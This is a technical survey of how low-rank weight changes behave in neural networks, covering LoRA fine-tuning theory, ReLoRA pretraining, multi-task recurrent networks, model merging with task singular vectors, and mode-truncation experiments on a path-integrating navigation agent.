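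The theory behind this result concerns a two-layer linear network. A random task direction has little overlap with a low-rank starting matrix. In 256 dimensions, the average squared overlap with a single direction is 1/256, so training has to add almost everything the task needs to a network that starts with rank one. A full-rank matrix responds to every direction, including the task direction, so it needs little change. A low-rank matrix also needs little change if it already points along the task direction, and Liu and colleagues suggest that evolution or early development may prepare brain circuits in this way.

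Pretrained weights plausibly have both advantages, since they have high rank and pretraining has fitted them to language. It is therefore not surprising that small changes are enough for fine-tuning. But Liu and colleagues measured the size of the change rather than its rank, so we can't infer from their result how many directions fine-tuning uses.

### A solvable model of pretraining and fine-tuning

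Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, derived how the quality of pretraining affects a rank-one update. Their model is a single attention layer with simplified weights. Pretraining learns a large symmetric matrix $\hat S$ that should match a target $S^*$. Fine-tuning freezes $\hat S$ and learns one vector $w$, which adds the rank-one matrix $ww^\top$. The data come from a target layer of the same form, so the low rank is an assumption of the model: the fine-tuning task differs from the pretraining task by exactly one direction.

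In the model, the amount of data scales with the number of unknowns. If each token is described by $D$ numbers, the number of examples is proportional to $D^2$ in pretraining and to $D$ in fine-tuning. With $D = 1000$, a symmetric matrix has about 500,000 independent entries, while the vector has 1,000.

When attention is linear, the errors left over from pretraining affect fine-tuning like random noise with variance

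$$\Delta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta}{2} + Q_0 - 2M + Q .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the noise in the data, $Q_0$ and $Q$ are the scaled squared sizes of $S^*$ and $\hat S$, and $M$ is their overlap. The last three terms sum to the squared distance between the target and what pretraining learned.

Suppose $Q_0 = 2$. Without pretraining, $Q$ and $M$ are zero and the extra noise is 2. With perfect pretraining, $Q$ and $M$ both equal 2 and the extra noise is zero. If the pretrained matrix has the right size but only half the overlap, with $Q = 2$ and $M = 1$, the extra noise is again 2, so pretraining has not helped. Multiplying $\hat S$ by $M/Q = 0.5$ lowers the extra noise to 1.5, because a smaller matrix adds less noise where it is wrong.

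In simulations with the usual softmax attention, better pretraining also reduced the number of examples that fine-tuning needed to reach a given error. The missing part had rank one throughout, so pretraining made the direction easier to find without lowering the rank. When a better real-world model needs less fine-tuning, the remaining change may likewise be easier to learn rather than lower in rank.

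### How pretraining changes the weights

Low-rank updates work much worse in pretraining than in fine-tuning. In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on web text, some with all weights free to change and others with LoRA at rank 128. They also trained some models with all weights free at first, usually for 5,000 of 20,000 steps, before switching to LoRA. Their method, ReLoRA, adds the adapter to the main weights every few thousand steps and starts a new one, so the total change can have a higher rank than any single adapter. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

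| Model size | Width | Unrestricted | LoRA from random weights | LoRA after a free start | ReLoRA after a free start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 33.81 | 47.44 | 34.73 | 34.46 |
| 130 million | 768 | 23.65 | 34.17 | 25.46 | 25.04 |
| 250 million | 768 | 22.39 | 36.60 | 22.86 | 22.48 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 18.66 | 57.11 | 19.73 | 19.32 |
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 16.83 | not given | 18.23 | 17.27 |

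LoRA did badly from random weights and fairly well after an initial period of unrestricted training. This suggests that high-rank changes are most needed early in pretraining. But limited capacity cannot fully explain LoRA's poor results, because its perplexity was worse for the 350-million-parameter model than for the smallest one, even though a rank-128 adapter has more parameters in a larger model. Unstable training may account for part of the gap.

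Lialin and colleagues also looked at the singular values of the weight change in the 350-million-parameter model. Unrestricted training produced many values between 0.1 and 1.0. With LoRA, which limits the rank of the change, most values were zero and a few were above 1.5. ReLoRA's spectrum was closer to that of unrestricted training. They concluded that pretraining makes high-rank changes over long stretches, and speculated that it is "locally low-rank" over short ones.

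This evidence is useful, but Lialin and colleagues measured the change from the weights at step 5,000 rather than from the random starting weights, so it leaves out the period when LoRA had the most trouble. They also counted singular values above a fixed threshold of 0.1, which does not separate learned patterns from accumulated noise. ReLoRA's success shows that a series of low-rank steps can be enough, but unrestricted training may not take such steps.

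Subtracting the random starting weights $W_0$ instead could inflate the rank, as in the small networks, if pretraining had erased much of them. Truncating $\Delta W$ and testing the language model would be more informative.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) measured the stable rank of the attention weights $W$ during pretraining, rather than of the change in $W$, and found that it drops sharply early on and then levels off. A square random matrix of width 1,000 has a stable rank of about 250, and one strong pattern can lower it to below 4. The sharp drop therefore suggests that training quickly builds some strong directions, though it may also make many weaker changes at the same time.

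*Logic Before Language* also trained some models on formal derivations before training them on any ordinary text. These models generally started language pretraining with a lower stable rank, so even within pretraining the spectrum depends on earlier training.

*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) compared the weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA models during pretraining with their final values. The relative sizes of the singular values settled early, but the weights kept changing for much longer. Those later changes could still have full rank, because a matrix can change in every direction while its singular values stay fixed. For example, rotating each pair of coordinates of the identity matrix by 60 degrees leaves all its singular values at 1, but the difference between the original and rotated matrices has full rank, and all of its singular values are also 1.

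Pretrained weight matrices $W$ are not low-rank either. *SMoA* (2026) cites measurements by Staats and colleagues that show a long tail of singular values in pretrained transformers, most of them well above numerical noise. Removing the small singular values can make the model's predictions worse, which suggests that a few directions don't hold everything the model has learned. But $W$ also includes whatever remains of the random starting weights, and the model may have come to rely on that remainder, as the small networks did.

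### More units in a small network

As a network gains units, the rank of its weight change might stay the same or grow in proportion to the number of units. If it grows in proportion, a rank of 8 at 256 units would become a rank of 128 at 4,096.

For the small recurrent networks, the evidence suggests that the rank of the weight change stays fixed as the network grows. Schuessler and colleagues used networks large enough that adding units no longer changed the learning dynamics. Their theory also suggests a fixed rank, since the weight change in a linear network without starting weights has at most two directions at any width.

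The overall size of $\Delta W$ also stays the same as units are added, while the size of $W_0$ grows as $g\sqrt N$. At $g = 0.9$, the size of $W_0$ is 14.4 for 256 units and 57.6 for 4,096. The typical change to a single weight therefore shrinks as the network grows. For a rank-one change with a singular value of 0.25, it is about 0.001 with 256 units and 0.00006 with 4,096.

Such tiny changes can still have a large effect because they act together and the network applies them repeatedly. If a pattern feeds 90% of its activity back to itself at each step, a constant input builds up to ten times its original strength, and at 95% it builds up to twenty times. Schuessler and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the network responds in proportion to its weight changes, even when each weight changes very little.

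These results are for networks of increasing size trained on the same task. People usually train larger language models on more data, so comparing models of different sizes can mix the effect of width with the effect of having more to learn.

### Larger pretrained models

Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning across existing models from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They would have preferred to pretrain the same model at many sizes, but that required too much computing. Larger models generally needed fewer coordinates, and other datasets showed the same trend. Among models of about 100 million parameters, the pretraining method also made a big difference, and RoBERTa did best.

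The models compared differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show that size alone lowers the intrinsic dimension. The experiment on pretraining time has fewer confounds because it used a single RoBERTa-Base model, trained for 200,000 steps and tested every 10,000. The number of coordinates needed to meet the 90% standard fell throughout, even though the standard became harder to meet as the model's own scores improved.

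Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this as compression, in which a better starting model allows a shorter description of a new task. For RoBERTa-Large, the description of the sentence-comparison task takes less than a kilobyte, but a shorter description does not imply a weight change of lower rank.

There is less evidence on how model size affects the adapter rank needed. The best rank for GPT-2 Medium was between 4 and 16, which Hu and colleagues considered similar to the best rank for GPT-3. GPT-3's matrices are 12 times as wide, so the same rank is a much smaller share of the maximum possible rank. The comparison is rough because the two models learned different tasks.

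A LoRA adapter of a given rank also has more trainable numbers in a larger model because, as Morris and colleagues point out, its size depends on the model's width. A rank-one adapter on the query and value matrices has about 98,000 trainable numbers in GPT-2 Medium and 4.7 million in GPT-3, which is 48 times as many. Even with only one trainable number per matrix, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have 560, because it has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices in each.

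If the main limit is how much information an adapter can store, as Thinking Machines suggests, a larger model should need a lower rank for the same dataset. If the same rank were instead just enough at every size, either the larger model would be using more trainable numbers than it needed, or something other than storage would be setting the limit. Telling these possibilities apart would require fine-tuning several sizes of one model family on the same data, choosing the learning rate separately for each size and rank.

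Lialin and colleagues compared two ranks while pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model that is 2,048 units wide. After 5,000 steps of unrestricted training and another 10,000 with ReLoRA, perplexity was 19.16 at rank 128 and 19.00 at rank 512. Quadrupling the rank lowered perplexity by less than 1%. This was one model over a fairly short run, but it shows that a wider matrix does not necessarily need a proportionally higher rank for each stretch of training.

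### Recurrence without a dense matrix

Some large language models are recurrent, which might seem to make them better counterparts of the small networks than transformers are. But their recurrence often works differently. Mamba, a type of state-space model, updates its memory by a rule of the form

$$h_{t+1} = \Lambda_t h_t + \text{input}_t ,$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is diagonal, meaning that all entries off the diagonal are zero. Each number in the memory $h_t$ fades at its own rate and does not feed into the others. Earlier versions of RWKV, another recurrent language model, also give each channel its own rate of decay.

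The rank of a change to a diagonal matrix is the number of diagonal entries that changed. Suppose a memory has 4,096 numbers, each with its own decay factor, and training raises every factor from 0.90 to 0.95. The change is 0.05 times the identity matrix, so it has rank 4,096, although a single number describes it completely. If training changes only one decay factor, the rank is one. In a dense matrix, a low rank means that many connections share a few patterns, which can't happen in a diagonal matrix because it has no connections between different units.

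The informative matrices in these models are the dense ones that carry information into and out of the memory. Mamba also computes its decay factors from the current token, so the weights that do this hold part of what it learns about memory. One can measure the $\Delta W$ of these matrices, truncate it and test the model, as Schuessler and colleagues did with the LSTM. Their result doesn't transfer to these models, because the LSTM's recurrent matrices are dense.

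Hybrid models combine such layers with attention layers, which have the same kinds of matrices as an ordinary transformer. An average rank over all the matrices would be hard to interpret, because changing a decay factor and changing a query matrix do different things. Truncating the changes in each type of layer separately would be more useful, since it would show which ability suffers.

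## How rank grows when one network learns many tasks

How fast the rank of the weight change grows with the number of tasks depends on how many directions the tasks share.

### Adding up the directions

If $T$ tasks each need $r$ directions in a matrix of width $N$, the combined weight change has a rank of

$$r \;\le\; \text{rank}(\Delta W) \;\le\; \min(Tr,\, N).$$

The rank is at the lower end of the range when all tasks use the same directions and their changes do not cancel, and at the upper end when the tasks share no directions. With $r = 8$ and no shared directions, 512 tasks fill a matrix of width 4,096, but only 32 are needed to fill one of width 256.

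Partial sharing slows the growth, but the growth can still be linear. If six of the eight directions are common to all tasks and each task adds two of its own, the rank is $6 + 2T$, and the wider matrix has room for 2,045 tasks. The growth levels off only if later tasks share more and more of their directions with earlier ones. If the $t$-th task added only $8/t$ new directions, 512 tasks would add about 55 in total.

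Tasks can also share half of a direction. Two tasks with the same input pattern $v$ but different output patterns $u_1$ and $u_2$ give

$$u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)\,v^\top .$$

The sum still has rank one, but the input $v$ now always produces both outputs together, which may ruin both tasks. A low rank is therefore desirable only if the network still performs every task.

In practice, patterns usually overlap partly. If two rank-one changes of strength 1 have input patterns with cosine $c$ and output patterns with the same cosine, their sum has singular values $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. At $c = 0.5$ these are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first direction holds 90% of the squared size and the 90% effective rank is one. Without the weak second direction, however, the matrix would give the same output for both tasks' input patterns.

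### A network whose tasks share nothing

Marschall et al., in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, a preprint that the journal eLife published together with its peer reviews, worked out what happens at the upper end of the range. They did not train a network. They built its weights as a sum over $P$ tasks,

$$W = \sum_{\mu=1}^{P} D_\mu \sum_{r=1}^{R} m_{\mu,r}\, n_{\mu,r}^\top ,$$

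where $D_\mu$ is the strength of task $\mu$. The patterns $m$ and $n$ are random and independent from one task to the next. Within a task they overlap in whatever way produces the desired activity, such as a steady oscillation or two stable states. The rank of $W$ is $PR$ until it reaches the number of neurons.

With two tasks, the stronger one suppresses the other, even in a very large network where their patterns are almost perpendicular. Separate directions in the weights do not prevent this, because the tasks share neurons and the squashing function flattens as those neurons saturate. In a simplified case, a task's activity sustains itself if the task's strength times the average slope of the squashing function is at least 1. Suppose the slope starts at 1 and the strengths are 2 and 1.5. Both activities grow at first, which lowers the slope until it settles at 0.5, where the first task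 just sustains itself. The product for the second task is then $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so its activity fades.

With many tasks, the small overlaps between their patterns also start to matter. Two random patterns of length one typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$, which is negligible on its own, but the effects of $P$ tasks add up like random steps to about $\sqrt{P/N}$. The total therefore depends on the ratio of tasks to neurons. In simulations, the dominant task's activity weakened gradually as this ratio rose and then collapsed. Beyond that point, no task dominated and the activity fluctuated irregularly.

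A modest increase in one task's strength $D_\mu$ can restore order. Once $D_\mu$ passes a threshold, that task's activity grows until it lowers the slope for all the others. Just above the threshold, single neurons still fluctuate, but the fluctuations average out in the task's own pattern. Increasing $D_\mu$ further stops the single-neuron fluctuations too. Each connection needs only a small change, of order $1/P$, because the network is already close to the threshold for many tasks.

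Selecting a task in this way leaves the rank of $W$ at $PR$, but the activity mostly stays within about $R$ dimensions. Recordings of a brain during one task therefore reveal little about the rank of its connections. If the network switches between tasks during a long recording, the dimension of the activity approaches $R$ times the number of tasks visited. For 150 tasks with two dimensions each, that is 300.

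The reviewers praised the analysis but questioned several of its conclusions. One pointed out that the collapse depends on the number of tasks only because Marschall et al. hold the strength of each task fixed. The relevant quantity is the overall strength of the random connections,

$$g_{\text{eff}}^2 = \frac{P}{N}\,R\,\langle D^2\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over tasks. Four times as many tasks at half the strength leave it unchanged. The critical ratio is therefore not a fixed limit on how many tasks fit into a network. But weaker tasks have a cost, since each would then need a larger boost relative to its usual strength to take over.

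The same reviewer objected that the preprint calls the fluctuations chaotic without demonstrating chaos, and that it calls its theory analytical although the equations often have to be solved numerically. The other reviewer noted that each task needs $2R$ patterns, so at most $N/(2R)$ tasks can have fully independent patterns. With $R = 2$, the limit is one task for every four neurons. The collapse in one simulation occurs near this ratio, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from unavoidable overlap and how much from the squashing function.

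This reviewer also questioned the claim that inputs cannot select a task. Marschall et al. tried only inputs along the patterns $m$, while trained networks routinely switch tasks in response to an input. The model also assumes no sharing between tasks, so it describes a worst case that training may avoid.

### Extra flexibility without extra rank

The model's winner-take-all behavior also depends on all neurons having the same statistics. Dubreuil and colleagues showed that several distinct populations of neurons let a low-rank recurrent network change its behavior without a higher rank. An input can saturate one population and leave another responsive, which changes how strongly a pattern feeds back on itself.

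The same rank-one matrix $u v^\top$ can sustain activity or let it fade, depending on the input. Its feedback is the sum of $v_i u_i$ over all neurons, with each term multiplied by that neuron's slope. If population A contributes 1.2 and population B contributes −0.9 when all slopes are 1, the feedback is 0.3 and activity fades. If an input then saturates population B and lowers its slopes to 0.1, the feedback rises to 1.11 and activity persists.

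The number of tasks can grow faster than the rank, because some tasks may only need existing directions at a different gain. The arithmetic at the start of this section assumes instead that each task needs its own $r$ directions.

### Shared motifs in trained networks

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks, and Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) showed that such networks build their behavior from dynamical motifs shared across tasks. One motif is a ring of stable states, which can hold an angle in memory. A ring needs two dimensions, so four tasks that each remember an angle would need eight dimensions with separate rings but two with a shared ring.

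The gradient contains a simple reason for this. If an example from task 2 has the activity $a_2$ and the error signal $e_2$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta\, e_2 a_2^\top$. When the network then performs task 1 with activity $a_1$, its response changes by

$$-\eta\,(a_2 \cdot a_1)\, e_2 .$$

If the two activities are perpendicular, training on one task has no immediate effect on the other. If they overlap, training on one task helps the other when their error signals are similar and hurts it when the signals point in opposite directions. For $a_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (1, 0, 1)$, a training step on task 2 changes the response on task 1 half as much as the response on task 2.

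Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, extended this calculation to whole trials of a recurrent network, where each change in activity also carries forward in time. They write $\delta z_{ij}$ for the change in task $i$'s activity that results from errors on task $j$, and compare it with the change that task $i$'s own errors cause:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\langle \delta z_{ii},\, \delta z_{ij}\rangle}{\lVert \delta z_{ii}\rVert\,\lVert \delta z_{ij}\rVert} .$$

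A value near 1 means that training on task $j$ shifts task $i$ in the direction that learning task $i$ requires, and a value near −1 means that it shifts task $i$ in the opposite direction.

They trained 20 networks of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs, on four tasks at once. The network had to point toward a stimulus in the two "pro" tasks and away from it in the two "anti" tasks. In one task of each kind, the network had to remember the stimulus after it disappeared, while in the other the stimulus stayed on. The tasks could therefore be grouped either as pro and anti or by whether they required memory.

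All 20 networks ended up grouping the tasks by direction, each shifting from the other grouping about 1,250 steps into training. Their activity showed little sign of the shift beforehand, but the accumulated interference measure favored grouping by direction from the start. The early gradients thus indicated which tasks would later share activity patterns.

The result held in a further sweep as long as the starting weights were not too strong. When they were very strong, the tasks overlapped more overall, but less predictably, so sharing depends on the starting weights as well as the tasks.

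Hazelden and colleagues compared activities and did not measure the rank of $\Delta W$. The two are related, because tasks that use the same activity patterns confine the gradient to the same input directions. But tasks with identical activity subspaces could still require different output patterns. The four tasks were also so similar that one would expect them to share activity patterns.

### Ten adapters on one recurrent core

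More separation can emerge if the architecture encourages it. Kumar, Mattar and Duncker (2026), in *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks*, trained a network to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Its core was an LSTM of 256 units that all movements shared. Ten adapters could modify the core's activity $h$, each through its own pair of matrices:

$$\Delta_k(h) = W_k^{\text{out}} \tanh\!\big(W_k^{\text{in}} h\big).$$

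Both matrices are 256 by 256, and training did not restrict their rank. A selector chose one adapter for the outward half of each movement and another for the return.

A single adapter changed the activity along only 5 or 6 dimensions, at a threshold of 95% of the variance. The changes from all ten adapters together spanned about 28 dimensions, and the activity of the core spanned about 30. Ten adapters with no overlap would have spanned about 55, so they seem to have shared roughly half of their dimensions.

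The figure of 28 may partly reflect a ceiling, because the adapters respond to a core whose activity has only about 30 dimensions. The trained selector also used just seven of the ten adapters for the five movements, since several movements had the same return. Kumar and colleagues stress that the 28 dimensions are dimensions of activity, and the adapters' weight matrices could have a much higher rank.

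A more informative comparison is with an ordinary multitask network, which received a label for the current movement and had no adapters. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap between the activity subspaces of two movements as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. It was 0.69 in the ordinary network and 0.18 in the network with adapters, whereas random subspaces of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. If we treat the overlap as the fraction of dimensions two movements share, a second movement would add about 4 dimensions to the first movement's 12 in the ordinary network, and about 20 to the first movement's 25 in the network with adapters.

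Both networks learned the same five movements, although the ordinary one also practiced the outward halves on their own. So the rate at which dimensions accumulate depends on more than the tasks. When Kumar and colleagues froze both networks and searched for a way to combine the learned pieces into a new movement, the network with adapters came about seven times closer to the target path. The experiment does not establish that separation caused this difference, because the architectures also differ in other ways.

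### How much of each task's change a large model needs

For larger models, the best evidence comes from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model without further training. Each copy has its own weight change, which the merging literature calls a task vector or task matrix. The simplest method, task arithmetic, sums these changes, rescales the sum and adds it to the pretrained weights.

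Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, applied the SVD to the weight changes of vision transformers fine-tuned on up to 20 image datasets, from handwritten digits to satellite photographs. For each task, they kept only the strongest 3% of the directions in each matrix of the smallest model's weight changes. Average accuracy over the 20 tasks fell by 1.5%, from 91.4%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 56.1%, so the truncated changes preserved about 96% of the improvement.

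This tests functional rank after full fine-tuning. In a matrix of width 768, 3% is about 23 directions. *Model Merging* (2026) relates the finding to gradients, since a short fine-tuning run changes the weights roughly along the gradient, which often has low rank. In speech recognition, *Exploring the potential and limitations of Model Merging for Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2026) similarly reports that the singular values of the weight changes fall steeply.

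If the 20 image tasks shared no directions, they would need about 460 of the matrix's 768, and 33 such tasks would use them all. These tasks are narrow, since the model only has to name what it sees, so a general-purpose assistant could run out of directions after fewer tasks unless its tasks shared some.

### What happens when the changes share a matrix

Gargiulo and colleagues also truncated each of $T$ tasks' weight changes to $1/T of the matrix's directions. They first tested the truncated changes one at a time. Then they made the patterns of different tasks perpendicular to one another, altering them as little as possible, and merged the changes. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of what the separately fine-tuned models achieved.

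| Tasks | Directions per task at width 768 | Truncated, one task at a time | Truncated, made perpendicular and merged | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 99.7 | 92.3 | 76.6 |
| 14 | 54 | 99.3 | 87.9 | 72.1 |
| 20 | 38 | 99.1 | 84.3 | 66.8 |

With 20 tasks, truncation lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and merging lowered it by another 15%. Merging therefore lowered accuracy because each task's directions also responded to, or overwrote, something that another task used, not because there were too few directions. A larger vision model kept 92.5% with 20 merged tasks, perhaps because its matrices are wider, though it was also a better model to begin with.

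Making the patterns perpendicular helped much more after truncation. With 20 tasks and full-rank changes, it raised accuracy only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 perpendicular patterns, so the procedure has to distort 20 sets of 768 severely. Twenty sets of 38 patterns fit because they total 760.

LoRA changes leave far more directions unused, but they still interfere with each other when merged. In *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024), eight rank-16 adapters on a vision transformer could occupy at most 128 of 768 directions, yet merging them with task arithmetic preserved only 63.7% of their accuracy. On Llama3-8B, six adapters for judging whether one sentence follows from another kept 90.2%. Those six datasets pose nearly the same problem, which probably makes their changes more compatible, but the difference between the models may also contribute.

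A toy example from the same paper shows that perpendicular weight changes can be incompatible. A network with two weights computes $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on one task moves the weights from zero to $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 1$, so the network detects positive inputs. Training on the other moves them from zero to $w_1 = -1$, $w_2 = 1$, so it detects negative inputs. The two changes are perpendicular, but their sum has $w_1 = 0$, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

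### How far the tasks overlap

To locate the overlap, Gargiulo and colleagues placed the output patterns of all tasks side by side in a matrix $U$, the input patterns in $V$, and the strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. Their interference score is the sum of the absolute entries of

$$(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I).$$

If all patterns are perpendicular, $U^\top U$ and $V^\top V$ equal the identity matrix $I$ and the score is zero. The score was highest in the first layers and fell sharply in deeper ones. Gargiulo and colleagues attribute this to early layers computing general features that many tasks use, while later layers specialize. If so, the joint rank should grow more slowly in early layers as the number of tasks increases. But the score also rises with the size of the weight changes, so it does not measure only the angle between patterns.

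*Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* compares tasks by applying their weight changes to the same inputs. Its measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is high when the outputs from two changes group the inputs in the same way. CKA across tasks was very high for full fine-tuning and much lower for LoRA. The paper suggests that each LoRA adapter is limited to a small subspace suited to its own dataset, and that these subspaces differ between adapters.

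High CKA does not imply shared directions, though. The changes $u_1 v^\top$ and $u_2 v^\top$ have a CKA of 1 even if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, because CKA ignores rotations of the output. Two unrelated random matrices of full rank can also have a CKA close to 1 when the inputs have few dimensions, since both roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Random matrices of rank 16 preserve these distances less well. Part of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA could therefore come from rank itself, including the rank added by the noisy tail of full fine-tuning.

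A better count is within reach of the same paper's method, which joins the weight changes of $n$ tasks side by side and applies one SVD:

$$\big[\Delta W^{(1)}, \Delta W^{(2)}, \dots, \Delta W^{(n)}\big] = U\,\Sigma\,\big[V^{(1)}, V^{(2)}, \dots, V^{(n)}\big]^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are output patterns that all tasks can use. Eight rank-16 adapters give between 16 and 128 of these patterns, and an effective number closer to 16 would mean that the tasks share more of them. Stacking the matrices vertically gives the corresponding count for input patterns.

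Several merging methods assume that tasks fall between these extremes. *No Task Left Behind* (2025) takes the leading directions of the summed changes as a common subspace, removes that subspace from each task's change, and adds the strongest of the remaining directions for each task. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) approximates a set of task vectors with fewer basis vectors. *GRAM* (2026) merges only tasks with compatible subspaces, so it produces several merged changes instead of one. These designs make sense if related tasks share directions and unrelated ones do not, but their success is only indirect evidence of this pattern.

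The weight changes for these tasks were also trained separately, so nothing in training kept one task's directions from interfering with another's. In joint training, the gradient includes the errors from all tasks and can correct interference as it arises. Merging experiments therefore cannot determine the rank a single network needs to learn the same tasks together.

### When more tasks lower the measured rank

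The rank of a merged change can even appear to fall as tasks accumulate. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how merged changes tend to concentrate their variance in a few dominant directions as more fine-tuned models are summed.

This can happen even if every task adds a new direction. Suppose each task's change has one direction of strength 1 that all tasks share and one of strength 2 that no other task uses, and all these directions are perpendicular. In the sum of $T$ changes, the shared direction has strength $T$ and each of the others still has strength 2.

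| Tasks | Algebraic rank | 90% effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 21 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 101 | 1 | 1.04 |

At 100 tasks, both graded measures give a rank of about one, but the network still needs all 101 directions if each task depends on its own. A measured rank that stays low as the number of tasks grows is therefore weak evidence that tasks share directions, unless the network can still do every task after truncation.

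Merging methods have this problem in practice. The speech-recognition study found that truncating and combining the changes suppressed many components and lost task-specific information, and it compensated by raising the smaller singular values. *AdaRank* (2025) found that a task's strongest directions tended to help that task most but also interfered significantly with the others. Keeping only the strongest directions may therefore be a poor way to combine several matrices, even though it gives the best low-rank approximation of each one.

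### Measuring the growth directly

Plotting functional rank against the number of tasks would answer the question more directly. One could draw sets of 1, 2, 4, ..., 64 tasks from a large pool, train one recurrent network on each set starting from the same random weights, and require the same performance on every task. Truncating $\Delta W$ would show the smallest rank at which each network can still perform all its tasks. Repeating this with different selections would keep one unusually hard task from determining the result.

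The slope of the curve on logarithmic axes would summarize how much the tasks share. If the rank grows as $T^\beta$, the slope $\beta$ is 0 when the tasks share all their directions and 1 when they share none. A rise from 8 directions for one task to 64 for 64 tasks would give $\beta = 0.5$.

The experiment would need a control trained on a single task for equally long, because more tasks usually mean more training steps, and accumulated noise can raise the effective rank, as it may have done when Biderman and colleagues trained on more data. The rank should stay flat as copies of one task are added and rise steeply as tasks with unrelated rules and separate inputs and outputs are added. If the two curves looked alike, the measure would be faulty. Truncating separately for each task would also help, because the SVD of the joint change can place a direction that one task needs below many that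 it doesn't.

Network width also affects how to interpret the curve. If it levels off at 200 directions in a 256-unit network, the matrix may only be close to its maximum rank of 256. The tasks do share directions if the curve still levels off at 200 in a network of 1,024 units.

The same design would work for fine-tuning a language model on growing mixtures of datasets, but the number of datasets is not always the number of tasks. Six datasets about whether one sentence follows from another may amount to little more than one task, and a single collection of instructions may contain hundreds of tasks.

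## What the leading directions encode and what the rest contributes

A truncated network can do well on average and still fail at something the test did not measure. Most truncation tests so far have used tasks with short answers and data similar to the training data. Small errors matter more when they accumulate, as in the navigation task that Hawes and Nolan studied.

### Finding a reward without landmarks

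A simulated agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward by stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or to move forward at a random speed. It receives that speed as an input, but not its position. On half of the trials, a cue is on while the agent is in the reward zone. The other trials have no cue, so the agent has to add up its speeds to estimate how far it has come, which is called path integration.

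Hawes and Nolan trained 162 networks of different designs by reinforcement learning, with all weights free to change. About half learned the task. The one they describe in detail has 512 recurrent ReLU units. It still found the zone when they halved or doubled all the speeds, so it was tracking distance rather than just counting time steps.

They then applied the SVD to the trained recurrent matrix $W$ and called each rank-one part a mode. The matrix had full rank, but its first two singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. In a purely random matrix of this size, even the largest would be about 2.4 times the mean. Activity in the first two modes followed the agent's location and contained almost no information about its speed. Later modes contained less information about location, and some contained much more about speed.

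| Modes kept, out of 512 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Over 75% of rewards at the training speeds, with many extra stops after the zone |
| 128 | No rewards on uncued trials at half speed |
| More than 128 | First stops about as accurate as the full network's at double speed |
| 224 or more | Over 99% of rewards at the training speeds |

The share of rewards is a lenient measure, because an agent that keeps stopping will collect the reward as soon as one of its stops falls in the zone. Training gave 20 points for a reward and deducted 0.2 for each unnecessary stop, so it took 100 unnecessary stops to cancel one reward. By this measure, some truncated networks seemed to do better at double speed than at the training speeds, although their first stops came too early.

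### Corrections from the weak modes

To find out what the later modes contribute, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. In the full network, activity in the first two modes moved away from the value for the correct location, then returned to it on the next step. When they cut the network to two modes just before that next step, the activity did not return. With four modes the remaining error was smaller, but matching the full network took more than 224 modes.

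A simplified model shows why missing corrections do the most harm at new speeds. In this model, speed is measured in multiples of the training average, and the leading modes amplify any departure from that average by half. A step at speed 3 therefore moves the location estimate by 4 instead of 3. A later mode that has stored the speed subtracts the extra 1 on the next step. Without that mode the errors remain, but at the training speeds they largely cancel because they are positive about as often as negative.

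If all speeds double, the estimate moves by 2.5 per step while the agent moves by 2, so the estimate reaches 100 when the agent is at 80. At half speed, the estimate moves by 0.25 and the agent by 0.5, and the agent would have to travel 200 units before stopping. The truncated networks made errors in the same directions. They stopped too early at double speed, and at half speed they either overshot or never stopped. (In the real network, the error also depends on the location.)

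Hawes and Nolan also cut individual connections between modes. If mode $i$ has strength $s_i$, output pattern $u_i$ and input pattern $v_i$, activity along $u_j$ drives it with the weight

$$u_i^\top W u_j = s_i\,(v_i \cdot u_j).$$

One can set such a weight to zero, convert the matrix back, and run the resulting network. At half speed, removing the connection from mode 1 or mode 2 to itself reduced uncued reward to 0%. Removing the self-connection of any tested mode from the fourth onward had no effect. Progressively removing the inputs from later modes to mode 1 or mode 2 also quickly reduced uncued reward to 0%, but removing the inputs to a later mode left it above 99%.

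In the formula, all the inputs to mode 1 are part of its pattern $v_1$. A network truncated to two modes therefore keeps every route from later modes into the first two, but it loses the recurrent connections that make the later modes active. The second experiment keeps those connections and cuts the routes. The agent fails in both experiments, which is good evidence that the leading modes depend on signals from the weaker ones.

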